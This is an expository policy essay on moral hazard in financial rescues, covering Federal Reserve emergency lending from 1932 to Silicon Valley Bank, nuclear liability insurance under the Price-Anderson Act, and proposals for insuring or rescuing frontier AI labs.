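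A penalty rate may still encourage banks to try other lenders first, as Bagehot's defenders argue, even if it also makes them choose riskier loans. Without a penalty rate, the bank in Repullo's model behaves much like American banks in the 1920s, which held less cash, though the evidence that they took more risk is mixed.

The result depends on a lender that can use good information to refuse a bad bank. In *The Lender of Last Resort*, Nijskens and Eijffinger model a bank whose failure would threaten the whole system, and there the lender does create moral hazard. When they add a government that can inject capital, strict conditions lead the bank to invest more but also to take excessive risk, while milder conditions reduce the risk but also some of the investment. Both models are reasons not to assume that harsher terms always make firms more careful. The terms have to affect the decision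 to take risk, and a charge does not affect it if the firm never pays when it fails.

### Premiums, capital and supervision

A flat insurance premium has the same defect. In the example above, the insurer would need to charge the association with no capital 13 if it took on the property venture and nothing if it left its assets alone. If the premium is the same either way, it gives the owners no reason to prefer safety. The state funds and the federal fund both charged by size rather than risk. Experience at Germany's savings banks hints that risk-based premiums can help. In 2003 their support fund announced that members would pay according to their risk, and would face closer monitoring and earlier intervention. Borrowers' safety scores improved further in 2004–06, although Gropp and colleagues cannot separate this from a slow response to losing the public guarantee.

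Low capital makes the problem worse because the owners have less to lose. The state laws set minimum ratios of capital to deposits, but insured banks tended to let their ratios fall towards the minimum. Small and newly founded banks responded most to insurance. A small insured bank gained 17.3 per cent more deposits than a large one, and a new one cut its capital ratio by 1.6 percentage points more than an established one. These banks had the least reputation to protect and would have found it hardest to attract depositors before insurance.

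Some supervisory measures reduced moral hazard at German banks. Dam and Koetter find in their draft that when the supervisor restricted managers' powers or rejected their appointments, the moral hazard effect on a bank's probability of distress fell by 0.62 percentage points. Fines reduced it by 0.45 points. Warnings, which supervisors used much more often, made no difference, and neither did limits on the bank's business. The evidence for fines is stronger than for measures against managers, because the result for fines holds under almost all other measures of risk, while the result for managers disappears.

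Letting banks stay out of a shared fund also reduced risk-taking, but it weakened the fund. Kansas made membership voluntary, and at least 35 per cent of its state banks stayed out. Insurance had clearly smaller effects on deposits, loans and cash there than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where membership was compulsory. But the banks that stayed out were better capitalised. Their capital averaged 25.1 per cent of assets in 1908, against 22.5 per cent for the banks that joined, and 17 per cent against 13 per cent by 1920. The Kansas fund therefore relied on the weaker banks to pay for one another's failures.

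## Emergency loans from Continental Illinois to Silicon Valley Bank

The funds in Kansas and Germany protected only banks. Since July 1932, the Federal Reserve has also been able to lend to other companies in an emergency, under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. It hardly used this power until 2008, when its loans under the section passed $700 billion.

### Loans to ordinary businesses

By the summer of 1932 fewer banks were failing, but the survivors were reluctant to lend. Congress voted to let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a new government lender, make loans to anyone, but President Hoover vetoed the bill. *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018) traces the section to Charles Hamlin, a Federal Reserve Board member who did not want the corporation to have that power. On 9 July, without telling his colleagues, Hamlin telephoned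 Senator Glass and suggested giving the power to the Reserve Banks instead. Glass attached the proposal to a small road-spending bill, and it became law twelve days after the call.

The section applied only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and five members of the Board had to agree. A Reserve Bank also needed evidence that the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks. The borrower had to offer short-term debt of the kinds member banks could rediscount, so a company with a sound factory but no customers' notes probably had nothing to pledge.

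The Board ruled that banks did not count as "corporations" under the provision. Sastry concludes that Congress meant the section to help merchants and manufacturers directly, rather than to stop bank runs. In four years the Reserve Banks made 123 loans, totalling $1.5 million. A typewriter manufacturer borrowed the most, $300,000, and a vegetable grower borrowed $250,000.

Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* attributes the low demand to an interest rate higher than member banks paid, and to later laws that offered businesses better terms. Under one, Section 13(b) of 1934, the Reserve Banks could lend working capital to established firms for up to five years. They approved 1,993 applications worth about $124.5 million in the first year and a half, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Lender of More Than Last Resort* (2002). A bank that took part in a loan had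 to bear 20 per cent of the risk. Demand then fell because the Reconstruction Finance Corporation lent on easier terms, and Congress repealed Section 13(b) in 1958. This lending is little evidence about moral hazard, since few firms could have planned around it.

In 1991 Congress removed the restriction on collateral, so a Reserve Bank could accept any collateral it found satisfactory. Senator Chris Dodd had proposed the change so that the Federal Reserve could lend to securities firms in a crash like that of 1987. The change attracted little notice at the time, but the rescues of 2008 depended on it.

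### Continental Illinois

The best-known rescue of the years in between was that of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and the seventh-largest in the country. In the mid-1970s it set out to become a leading lender to business. According to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, its business loans grew from about $5 billion in 1976 to over $14 billion in 1981. Illinois law largely prevented banks from opening branches, so Continental had few ordinary depositors and borrowed most of its money in large, short-term sums that it constantly had to renew.

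These lenders had no insurance on most of what they lent, so they had a strong reason to watch the bank. For years they saw little wrong. An analyst called Continental "one of the finest money-center banks going" in 1981, and one rating agency still rated it AAA in March 1982. That July, Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma failed, and it emerged that Continental had bought $1 billion of Penn Square's speculative oil and gas loans. American lenders then became wary, and Continental turned to foreign lenders, who charged more.

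In May 1984 rumours about Continental Illinois reached foreign lenders, who withdrew more than $6 billion in under two weeks. The bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the discount window by 11 May, and sixteen large banks publicly declared their support on 15 May, but neither stopped the run. On 17 May the FDIC promised to protect all of the bank's creditors, insured or not, and lent it $2 billion. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* dates the end of the run to that announcement, but withdrawals continued into the summer while officials looked for a buyer. They found none, so the FDIC took over the bank, put in $1 billion of capital and installed new managers.

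The shareholders eventually lost everything, and most of the directors had to leave. The R Street Institute therefore calls the rescue a bailout of the bank's creditors. Wiping out the shareholders dealt with only part of the moral hazard, because creditors who expect full repayment have no reason to charge a risky bank higher interest.

That September the Comptroller of the Currency, Todd Conover, who supervised national banks, told Congress that the government would not currently allow any of the 11 largest banks to fail. In *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, O'Hara and Shaw (1990) used the announcement to estimate how much this protection was worth to shareholders. They used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return expected from the market's movement that day. If a bank's shares normally match the market's percentage moves but rise 3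 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, the other 2 points count as the effect of the news.

Shares in the protected banks gained and shares in the others lost, by amounts that depended on each bank's size and solvency. Although Continental's shareholders had just lost everything, protection still benefits a bank's owners while the bank survives, because creditors who feel safe lend to it at lower rates. O'Hara and Shaw also found that investors reacted to the policy as the *Wall Street Journal* had described it, which differed slightly from the policy Conover intended. This suggests that officials have limited control over investors' expectations of a rescue.

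Other evidence comes from what banks paid to become large. Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, studied mergers between 1991 and 2004. In eight deals that took the combined bank past $100 billion of assets, buyers paid at least $15 billion more than they otherwise would have, or nearly $2 billion a deal. They may have paid some of this for other advantages of size. But the mergers came after a 1991 law that tried to limit rescues of large banks, so buyers may not have believed the limits would hold.

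### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

In 2008 the Federal Reserve used Section 13(3) to create six lending programmes open to many firms. It also gave special help to four companies, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* lists as AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America. Lehman Brothers asked for help but did not get it.

| | Bear Stearns, March | Lehman Brothers, September | AIG, September |
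| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan | $12.9 billion for a weekend, then $29 billion | None to the parent company | Up to $85 billion |
| Collateral | About $30 billion of mostly mortgage-related assets | Too little, officials later said | Most of the company's assets, including shares in its insurance subsidiaries |
| Interest on the main loan | The discount rate for banks, 2.5% when announced | None | 8.5 points above the rate between banks, over 11% in total |
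| Shareholders | $10 a share, against a peak above $170 | Lost everything | Gave up 79.9% of the company |
| Reason given | Its sudden failure would spread to other firms and markets | No lawful way to lend | Its failure would hurt the many banks it had insured |

Bear Stearns was an investment bank that relied on overnight borrowing. When its lenders withdrew, JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it but did not want some of its mortgage assets. The New York Reserve Bank lent $29 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane, to buy those assets, and JPMorgan agreed to bear roughly the first $1 billion of losses. A fall of about 4 per cent in the assets' value would therefore have used up the Reserve Bank's protection, whereas New York's bankers had insisted on a margin of 25 per cent when they lent to one another in the nineteenth century.

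Six months later Lehman was in similar trouble. Barclays considered buying it, but British regulators would not let Barclays guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress the following week that investors had had time to prepare for the failure. He and other officials later said instead that Lehman had too little collateral for the Fed to lend lawfully. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records for his 2018 book *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* and concluded that Lehman had enough collateral. He found no sign that officials had carefully assessed it at the time, and thought they were swayed by political anger over Bear Stearns. Officials reply that Lehman was insolvent, so a loan would only have paid off the creditors who ran first.

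Some creditors had probably expected another rescue. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that its customers treated like a bank account, still held $785 million of Lehman's debt when Lehman failed. The fund could no longer repay its customers in full, and customers of similar funds rushed to withdraw their money.

The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend to AIG, an insurance company that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. Like the loans Bagehot recommended, this one was backed by broad collateral and carried a high rate. But the rate weakened AIG further, and officials reduced it in November. That month the New York Reserve Bank also financed the purchase of many of the securities that AIG had insured. AIG's shareholders had lost heavily from its mistakes, but the banks holding these securities got their full face value,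 counting the collateral they had already received from AIG.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Extensions of Credit by Federal Reserve Banks* (2015) reports that borrowers repaid every loan from the crisis programmes, with interest. Repayment was good for taxpayers, but it doesn't prove that the loans were safe when officials made them. AIG, for instance, also needed capital from the Treasury.

### The limits Congress added in 2010

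The Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the crisis, ended the Federal Reserve's power to lend to a single company of its choice. A borrower must now be a "participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility". The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance, and the collateral must be enough to protect taxpayers from losses. Insolvent borrowers cannot take part.

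The law left much of the detail to the Federal Reserve Board. The Board's first draft of the rule banned programmes meant to save "a single and specific company", but critics pointed out that the Board could still put two failing companies into one programme. The final rule, which took effect in 2016, closed this gap. A programme must provide cash to an identifiable market or part of the financial system, have at least five eligible borrowers, and not be meant to save any particular companies from bankruptcy. The Board acknowledges that the rule would prohibit loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG.

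The rule also requires a penalty rate, meaning one above the market rate in normal times. Suppose a type of loan usually costs 4 per cent but 12 per cent in a panic. The Federal Reserve could charge 6 per cent, which is cheap during the panic but expensive afterwards. This encourages borrowers to repay promptly but does little to make them try private lenders first.

### Lending to companies in 2020

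When markets seized up in March 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy the bonds of large companies, most of them outside finance. It later offered loans to medium-sized businesses through their banks. In the CARES Act, Congress gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to absorb losses on these programmes and other emergency lending.

The Federal Reserve's promise to buy corporate bonds in spring 2020 did more to help companies borrow than its purchases did. Companies sold record amounts of bonds to private investors that spring, before the Federal Reserve had bought any. It eventually bought about $14 billion of corporate bonds and bond funds, a small fraction of what it had offered to buy. This resembles the guarantee in Diamond and Dybvig's model, which costs nothing if everyone believes it. But the low cost in 2020 does not account for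 any moral hazard, because investors may now lend to riskier companies in the expectation of the same help in the next crisis.

The Federal Reserve required medium-sized businesses to accept limits on dividends, share buybacks and executives' pay. It set no such limits on dividends or pay for large companies whose existing bonds it bought. These companies had not caused the pandemic, so there was less reason to punish them than a bank that had made bad loans. Banks lending to the medium-sized businesses generally kept only 5 per cent of each loan, compared with 20 per cent under Section 13(b).

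Seligson (2025), a law-review note, treats the bond purchases as resting on both Section 13(3) and the CARES Act. The distinction between the two could matter in a future case because Congress took back most of the unused CARES Act money at the end of 2020. Some critics wanted clearer rules, and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) proposed a replacement for the 2010 framework.

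### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many technology companies, and more than 90 per cent of the money was above the insurance limit. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government protected all its depositors, but not its shareholders or bondholders. The FDIC recovered the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a special charge that fell mostly on large banks.

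To prevent more runs, the Federal Reserve used Section 13(3) to offer banks loans for up to a year against government-backed bonds. Unusually, it valued the bonds at face value rather than market price. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent is worth only about 80 per cent of its face value when new bonds pay 4 per cent. A bank that owned such bonds with a face value of 100 and owed depositors 92 would get only about 80 by selling them, too little to repay everyone. Under the new programme, it could borrow up to 100, enough to repay them all.

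The collateral would then be worth 12 less than the 92 the bank needed to borrow. Mehrling's test, whether the collateral would be good in normal times, does not clearly justify such a loan. The government would certainly repay the bonds in full, but their prices had fallen because interest rates had risen, and the end of a panic would not reverse that. The bank would also pay more interest on the loan than it earned on the bonds. The programme protected the Federal Reserve by giving it a claim on the rest of the bank's assets, and the Treasury provided $25 billion to cover losses.

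The interest rate was only 0.1 percentage points above a market rate. By January 2024 banks could borrow at about 4.9 per cent and deposit the money at a Reserve Bank for 5.4 per cent, a profit of $500,000 a year on every $100 million. Borrowing rose to over $160 billion, although the panic had ended months earlier. The Federal Reserve then raised the rate and stopped making new loans in March. The episode shows how quickly banks respond to generous loan terms, though it was not the recklessness that critics of rescues usually have in mind.

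Silicon Valley Bank had not arranged to borrow enough from the discount window before the run, and regulators are still debating how to make banks better prepared. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, described a new online system that handles 60 per cent of discount window loans. He hopes such improvements will make healthy banks less hesitant to borrow (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says*). But faster paperwork may not remove the stigma of borrowing. In June the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, called that problem unsolved (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*).

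A proposed reform of the discount window would let a bank count what it is able to borrow there towards the cash and easily sold assets that regulators require. Banks would have a reason to pledge collateral in advance, but they could also hold less cash of their own, as banks did in the 1920s. In *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*, Koroes (2026) reports that Jeffrey Lacker, a former head of the Richmond Reserve Bank, considers it "unwise" to count unused borrowing capacity. His objection seems strongest if the rule lets banks replace their own cash one for one with borrowing capacity. Regulators could instead require banks to pledge collateral in advance without lowering any other requirement, although banks would then bear the cost.

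### Why firms might take the same risks

Dodd-Frank made it harder to rescue a single company but left the Federal Reserve free to help many at once. Two theories suggest that this kind of help creates its own moral hazard.

In *Too Many to Fail* (2007), Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer model a government that decides how to respond only after banks have failed. A healthy bank can buy a single failed bank, but when many fail together, too few healthy buyers remain, so the government prefers to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make similar investments, so that they will fail at the same time. The government would like to promise not to help, but it would break that promise in a crisis. Small banks have the strongest reason to copy one another, because nobody would rescue a small bank that failed alone.

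A simplified example shows when banks profit from copying each other's investments. Two banks each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If their investments are unrelated, each bank has a 9 per cent chance of failing alone, which leaves its owners with nothing, and a 9 per cent chance of surviving while its rival fails, which lets it buy the rival cheaply and gain *g*. There is a 1 per cent chance that both fail, in which case a rescue leaves each bank's owners with *b*. If the banks make identical investments, one never fails without the other, so the chance of a joint failure rises to 10 per cent.

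| Investments | Owners' expected gain from failures |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 0.09*g* + 0.01*b* |
| Identical | 0.10*b* |

Bank owners do better by making the same investments as other banks whenever *b* is greater than *g*, that is, when a rescue is worth more to them than a cheap purchase. A rescuer can therefore discourage copying by leaving the owners of failed banks with very little. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski's argument for rescues depends on a similar condition.

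*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), by Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole, focuses more on how banks fund themselves. Some kinds of support, such as a cut in interest rates, help every borrower and have costs for the whole economy. A central bank will accept those costs only if enough banks are in trouble, so each bank's best funding choice depends on what the others do.

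Suppose short-term borrowing raises a bank's average profit by 4 before crisis losses. A crisis has a one-in-five chance of happening, and the bank would lose 30 in it without support or 5 with support. If the other banks are cautious, no support will come, and short-term borrowing costs the bank 2 on average (4 − 0.2 × 30). If most of the others also borrow short-term, support will come, and the bank gains 3 on average (4 − 0.2 × 5). The same bank would therefore be cautious in the first case and take the risk in the second. Farhi and Tirole favour limiting risky funding before a crisis because a promise not to help afterwards is hard to believe.

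Neither model proves that firms behave this way. Many banks held similar mortgage securities before 2008, but that may have been because they shared a mistaken belief about house prices. The models do show a weakness in requiring at least five eligible borrowers, because a company that cannot be rescued alone has more reason to take the same risks as other firms. AI labs that depend on the same chip suppliers and investors might run into trouble together even without intending to.

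### Could the Federal Reserve lend to an AI lab?

A frontier lab is not a bank, so it cannot borrow from the discount window. The Reserve Banks can lend to any company against US government bonds, but a lab that owned enough of those could sell them instead of borrowing. Otherwise it would need an emergency loan under Section 13(3), as set out in the Federal Reserve Board's *Section 13. Powers of Federal Reserve Banks*. Five Board members would have to find that circumstances were unusual and exigent, and the lab would have to be unable to get enough credit from banks.

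A loan to save one lab from bankruptcy would clearly be illegal. A programme that several labs could use is a harder case. Emergency programmes must be for "providing liquidity to the financial system", and opponents would argue that AI developers are not part of that system. Supporters could point to 2020, when the Federal Reserve supported the corporate bond market by buying the bonds of ordinary companies. By the same reasoning, it could support a market for data-centre debt, where labs could borrow alongside many other companies. Opponents might answer that Congress had specifically supported the 2020 programmes in the CARES Act.

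A programme for frontier labs alone would be much easier to challenge legally. At least five borrowers must meet all of its conditions, and there may not be five frontier labs that do. Google and Meta, for example, might not qualify if they could still borrow elsewhere. Even with five, the programme would be illegal if its real purpose was to save one of them. The minimum of five comes from the Board's own rule, so the Board could change it after consulting the Treasury, but the statute would still require broad eligibility.

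The solvency test would be easier for some labs to pass than it sounds. A company counts as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days. A lab that loses billions a year can pass as long as investors' money covers its bills. So can a lab facing enormous claims for harm caused by its models, provided it disputes them. But the Federal Reserve may also judge a company insolvent from its accounts or other documents, and lawyers could disagree about how to value undecided lawsuits. A chief executive may certify that the lab is solvent. If the certificate is knowingly false in an important respect, the loan falls due immediately and the Federal Reserve must refer the matter to law enforcement.

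Collateral would probably be the biggest practical obstacle. A Reserve Bank must give every asset a lending value that protects taxpayers. It could value data centres and customers' contracts, but other lenders may already have a claim on them. Chips lose value as better ones appear. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, might be worth a great deal to a rival today and little after the next release, and selling them to the highest bidder could be dangerous. The Federal Reserve's 2023 programme did not use market prices, but it lent against bonds that the government stood behind, so it offers little support for valuing a half-trained model generously. Treasury money could cover losses, as it did in 2020 and 2023, though lawyers might dispute whether this can make up for weak collateral.

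The Treasury Secretary would also have to approve the programme, even if the administration had promised not to rescue AI companies. Congress would learn who had borrowed, how much and on what terms within seven days of the Board's decision. The law would not oblige the Federal Reserve to lend, so it could still refuse a lab that met every condition.

It is less clear what the Federal Reserve could demand in return. A former major shareholder of AIG sued over the 79.9 per cent stake that the government took in 2008. In 2015 a judge ruled that Section 13(3) had not allowed the Federal Reserve to demand the stake, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017, finding that any claim belonged to AIG. If the Federal Reserve cannot take shares, it loses one of the most direct ways to make a lab's owners pay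 for the rescue.

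## The nuclear industry's shared insurance and its use as a model for AI

Emergency loans help firms that cannot pay their debts, but they do not compensate people whom a firm has injured. After a bad enough accident, the firm may have too little money to compensate them itself. Congress faced this problem in the 1950s, when the threat of enormous claims discouraged private companies from building nuclear reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited those claims and required insurance to pay them. The Act, which Congress extended in 2024 to the end of 2065, now makes the owners of all large American reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them.

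### Who pays for a $10 billion accident

A reactor's owner is liable for all the damage an accident does to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radioactivity, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that the owner was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the two layers of insurance that compensate victims.

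The first layer is ordinary liability insurance. Each site must carry the most that the market offers, currently $500 million, and buys it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million in 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

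The second layer costs the owners nothing until an accident does more than $500 million of damage. Then the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay an equal charge for each reactor. The charge is capped at $158 million, or $165.9 million if claims look likely to use up the money. The two layers together provide about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above that limit, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

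| Source of money | Most it can pay | $10 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The site's own insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Equal charge on 95 reactors | $15.8 billion | $9.5 billion ($100 million each) | $15.8 billion ($165.9 million each) |
| Congress, if it agrees | No set amount | Nothing | Up to $3.7 billion |

After a $10 billion accident, a company with one reactor would owe $100 million and a company with ten would owe $1 billion. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same charge per reactor as everyone else. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the payments would run into a fifth year. This limit protects the other owners' finances, but victims might have to wait for some of their money.

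No accident has yet reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. A much larger accident could exceed the limit. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the Japanese public, according to media reports. The limit for a similar American accident, also involving three reactors, would be $47.8 billion.

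### How owners came to inspect one another

If a company with a single reactor has an accident, the other owners pay almost 99 per cent of the second layer. They may also suffer from the public's reaction. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) attributes the companies' support for the institute to their recognition that any one company's actions affect all the others.

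INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 such employees in 2025. The teams rate each plant against standards that often go beyond federal rules. INPO keeps the details of its findings from the public so that staff will speak frankly. The old clearing houses also kept the details of their members' books private.

In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO says that it shows its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, and that the results of its inspections affect what members pay for insurance. NEIL covers damage to the owners' own property. It is the only company that sells the $1.06 billion of cover that each site must have for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor.

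*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) points out that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A company that INPO suspended would therefore have trouble getting insurance. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a company, but it had used its influence in other ways. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's history of INPO in which a company's managers ignored the institute's warnings. INPO passed the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

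NEIL's members also stand to lose money if its claims exceed its funds. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, NEIL can then charge each member ten times its yearly premium, though it has never done so. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, which makes it more likely that they could pay.

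### Did the inspections make reactors safer?

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. By the end of 2024 median output was above 93 per cent, although automatic shutdowns had increased for a time in late 2023 and early 2024.

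These are the industry's own figures, and they cannot isolate INPO's contribution because every plant belonged to it and the NRC was supervising the same plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the companies, the NRC and INPO together for the previous 20 years' improvement. INPO also missed problems, or failed to get them fixed. In 2002, after more than two decades of INPO inspections, serious damage was found in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO later blamed this partly on the plant's weak safety culture.

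Nuclear plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act, following the Three Mile Island accident and a presidential inquiry, so insurance alone didn't lead them to do it. The inspections probably helped, because owners had money at stake and INPO could put heavy pressure on a careless member. But the evidence doesn't show how much they helped, or whether they would have worked without a government regulator.

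### The cap and the shared charge

Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the damage above it. They argue that this makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is and protects owners from the consequences of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, at little cost to taxpayers. Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent adds that a company can never pay more than it has, so its liability is limited even without the Act.

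Suppose a company worth $5 billion owns one reactor, and an accident there does $12 billion of damage. Without the Act or any insurance, the company would lose everything and its victims would receive $5 billion. Under the Act, the victims would receive the full $12 billion, and the company would be charged only $121 million. The damage is below the cap, so the cap has no effect, and the shared charge accounts for most of the reduction in the company's loss.

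The charge also takes no account of how safe each plant is, a fault it shares with the flat premiums that American banks paid for deposit insurance. The system therefore depends on inspectors to enforce safety, because the charge doesn't reward it. An owner would still lose its reactor in a serious accident, which gives it another strong reason to be careful.

Trout's defence of the cap works best for companies worth less than the cap. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce how much AI developers do without making them more careful. But a lab worth more than the cap would have less to lose with it than without it.

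### What insurers would cover in 2025 and 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance market that is only starting to deal with AI. Many ordinary business policies cover harm from AI because nobody thought to exclude it, so insurers have taken on the risk without charging for it. Nearly half of underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature system for governing AI agents, which act with little human supervision.

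Some insurers have written AI exclusions into their policies. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are trying to provide the missing cover. The new policies differ widely in what they cover and are better suited to routine losses, such as an improper refund or a leaked customer file, than to a catastrophe. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover because insurers were reluctant to take on claims of several billion dollars.

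Insurers have good reasons to hesitate to cover AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists tests that an insurable risk should meet, including that losses happen by chance, that their maximum size is limited, and that the premium is acceptable to both sides. Losses from AI are hard to limit because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

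Insurers can add to the damage from a disaster if they suddenly withdraw cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Large building projects stopped because bank loans often required this cover, and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers could respond to a major AI accident in a similar way.

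California has so far done more to reveal AI risks than to decide who should pay for them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophes.

### A mutual insurer for AI labs

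Trout's 2026 article, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, proposes that the labs insure one another through a mutual like NEIL. The labs would pay premiums based on how risky their work was and how much of it they did. The mutual would pay for catastrophic harm, and the government might cover losses too large for the mutual to pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger insurance market, but did the research before joining the company and without its funding.

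The main protection against moral hazard would be inspection. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurance works as regulation if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. This is more likely if firms were already taking too little care. Trout sees several reasons to think AI labs are. They are racing for customers, their rivals can copy much of their safety research, they may expect a government rescue, and they could not pay for the worst harm they might do.

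Trout would therefore require a few large developers to insure only against catastrophes, since customers already punish a lab for ordinary faults in its products. A lab could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent, because the lab would in effect be inspecting itself.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose criticism Trout answers, doubt that insurers will price AI risk in a way that makes labs safer. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, describes how an insurer that knew little about two labs might put them in the same price band, even if only one tested its models thoroughly. The careful lab would then subsidise the careless one. The memo also warns that insured labs might test less and release riskier models. Its remedies are to make labs bear part of each loss, adjust premiums to risk, and check that labs do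 what they promised.

Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages labs from taking on too much risky work, because the premium grows with the amount they do. He also points out that nuclear insurers had little data in the 1970s but estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. AI is easier to test than a reactor, but it changes so much faster that a lab's premium might be out of date within months.

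A mutual of AI labs would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If five labs shared a $9.5 billion bill equally, each would owe $1.9 billion, instead of the $100 million that each reactor's owner would pay. The labs would have a much stronger reason to watch one another, but a single accident could put them all in financial difficulty. They compete more directly than most electricity companies, so they may not want a rival's staff examining their models. Trout argues that mutuals have the best record of combining inspection with lasting financial protection. But German banks that expected help from their rescue funds took more risk, even though their associations audited them.

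Trout and colleagues suggest two additions. One is to make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt lab still owes its victims. The other is catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. These bonds would bring in money from outside the industry, but they are expensive, and someone would still have to estimate how likely the disaster is.

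### The government as insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, paying for losses from disasters too large for any private insurer to cover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also used the phrase "insurer of last resort." Trout argues that the government already carries this risk, since nobody would believe a promise to refuse all help after a catastrophe, and so it might as well charge for the coverage.

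Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. Suppose experts thought a planned model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The fee would equal the expected loss, which is $50 million. A developer that halved the risk by spending $10 million on safeguards would save $25 million in fees. The fee is meant to limit moral hazard by making developers pay for risk before anything goes wrong.

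The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. If they predict on average that 20 per cent will choose 1 in 10,000, and 40 per cent do, those who chose it earn a bonus. This encourages honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do.

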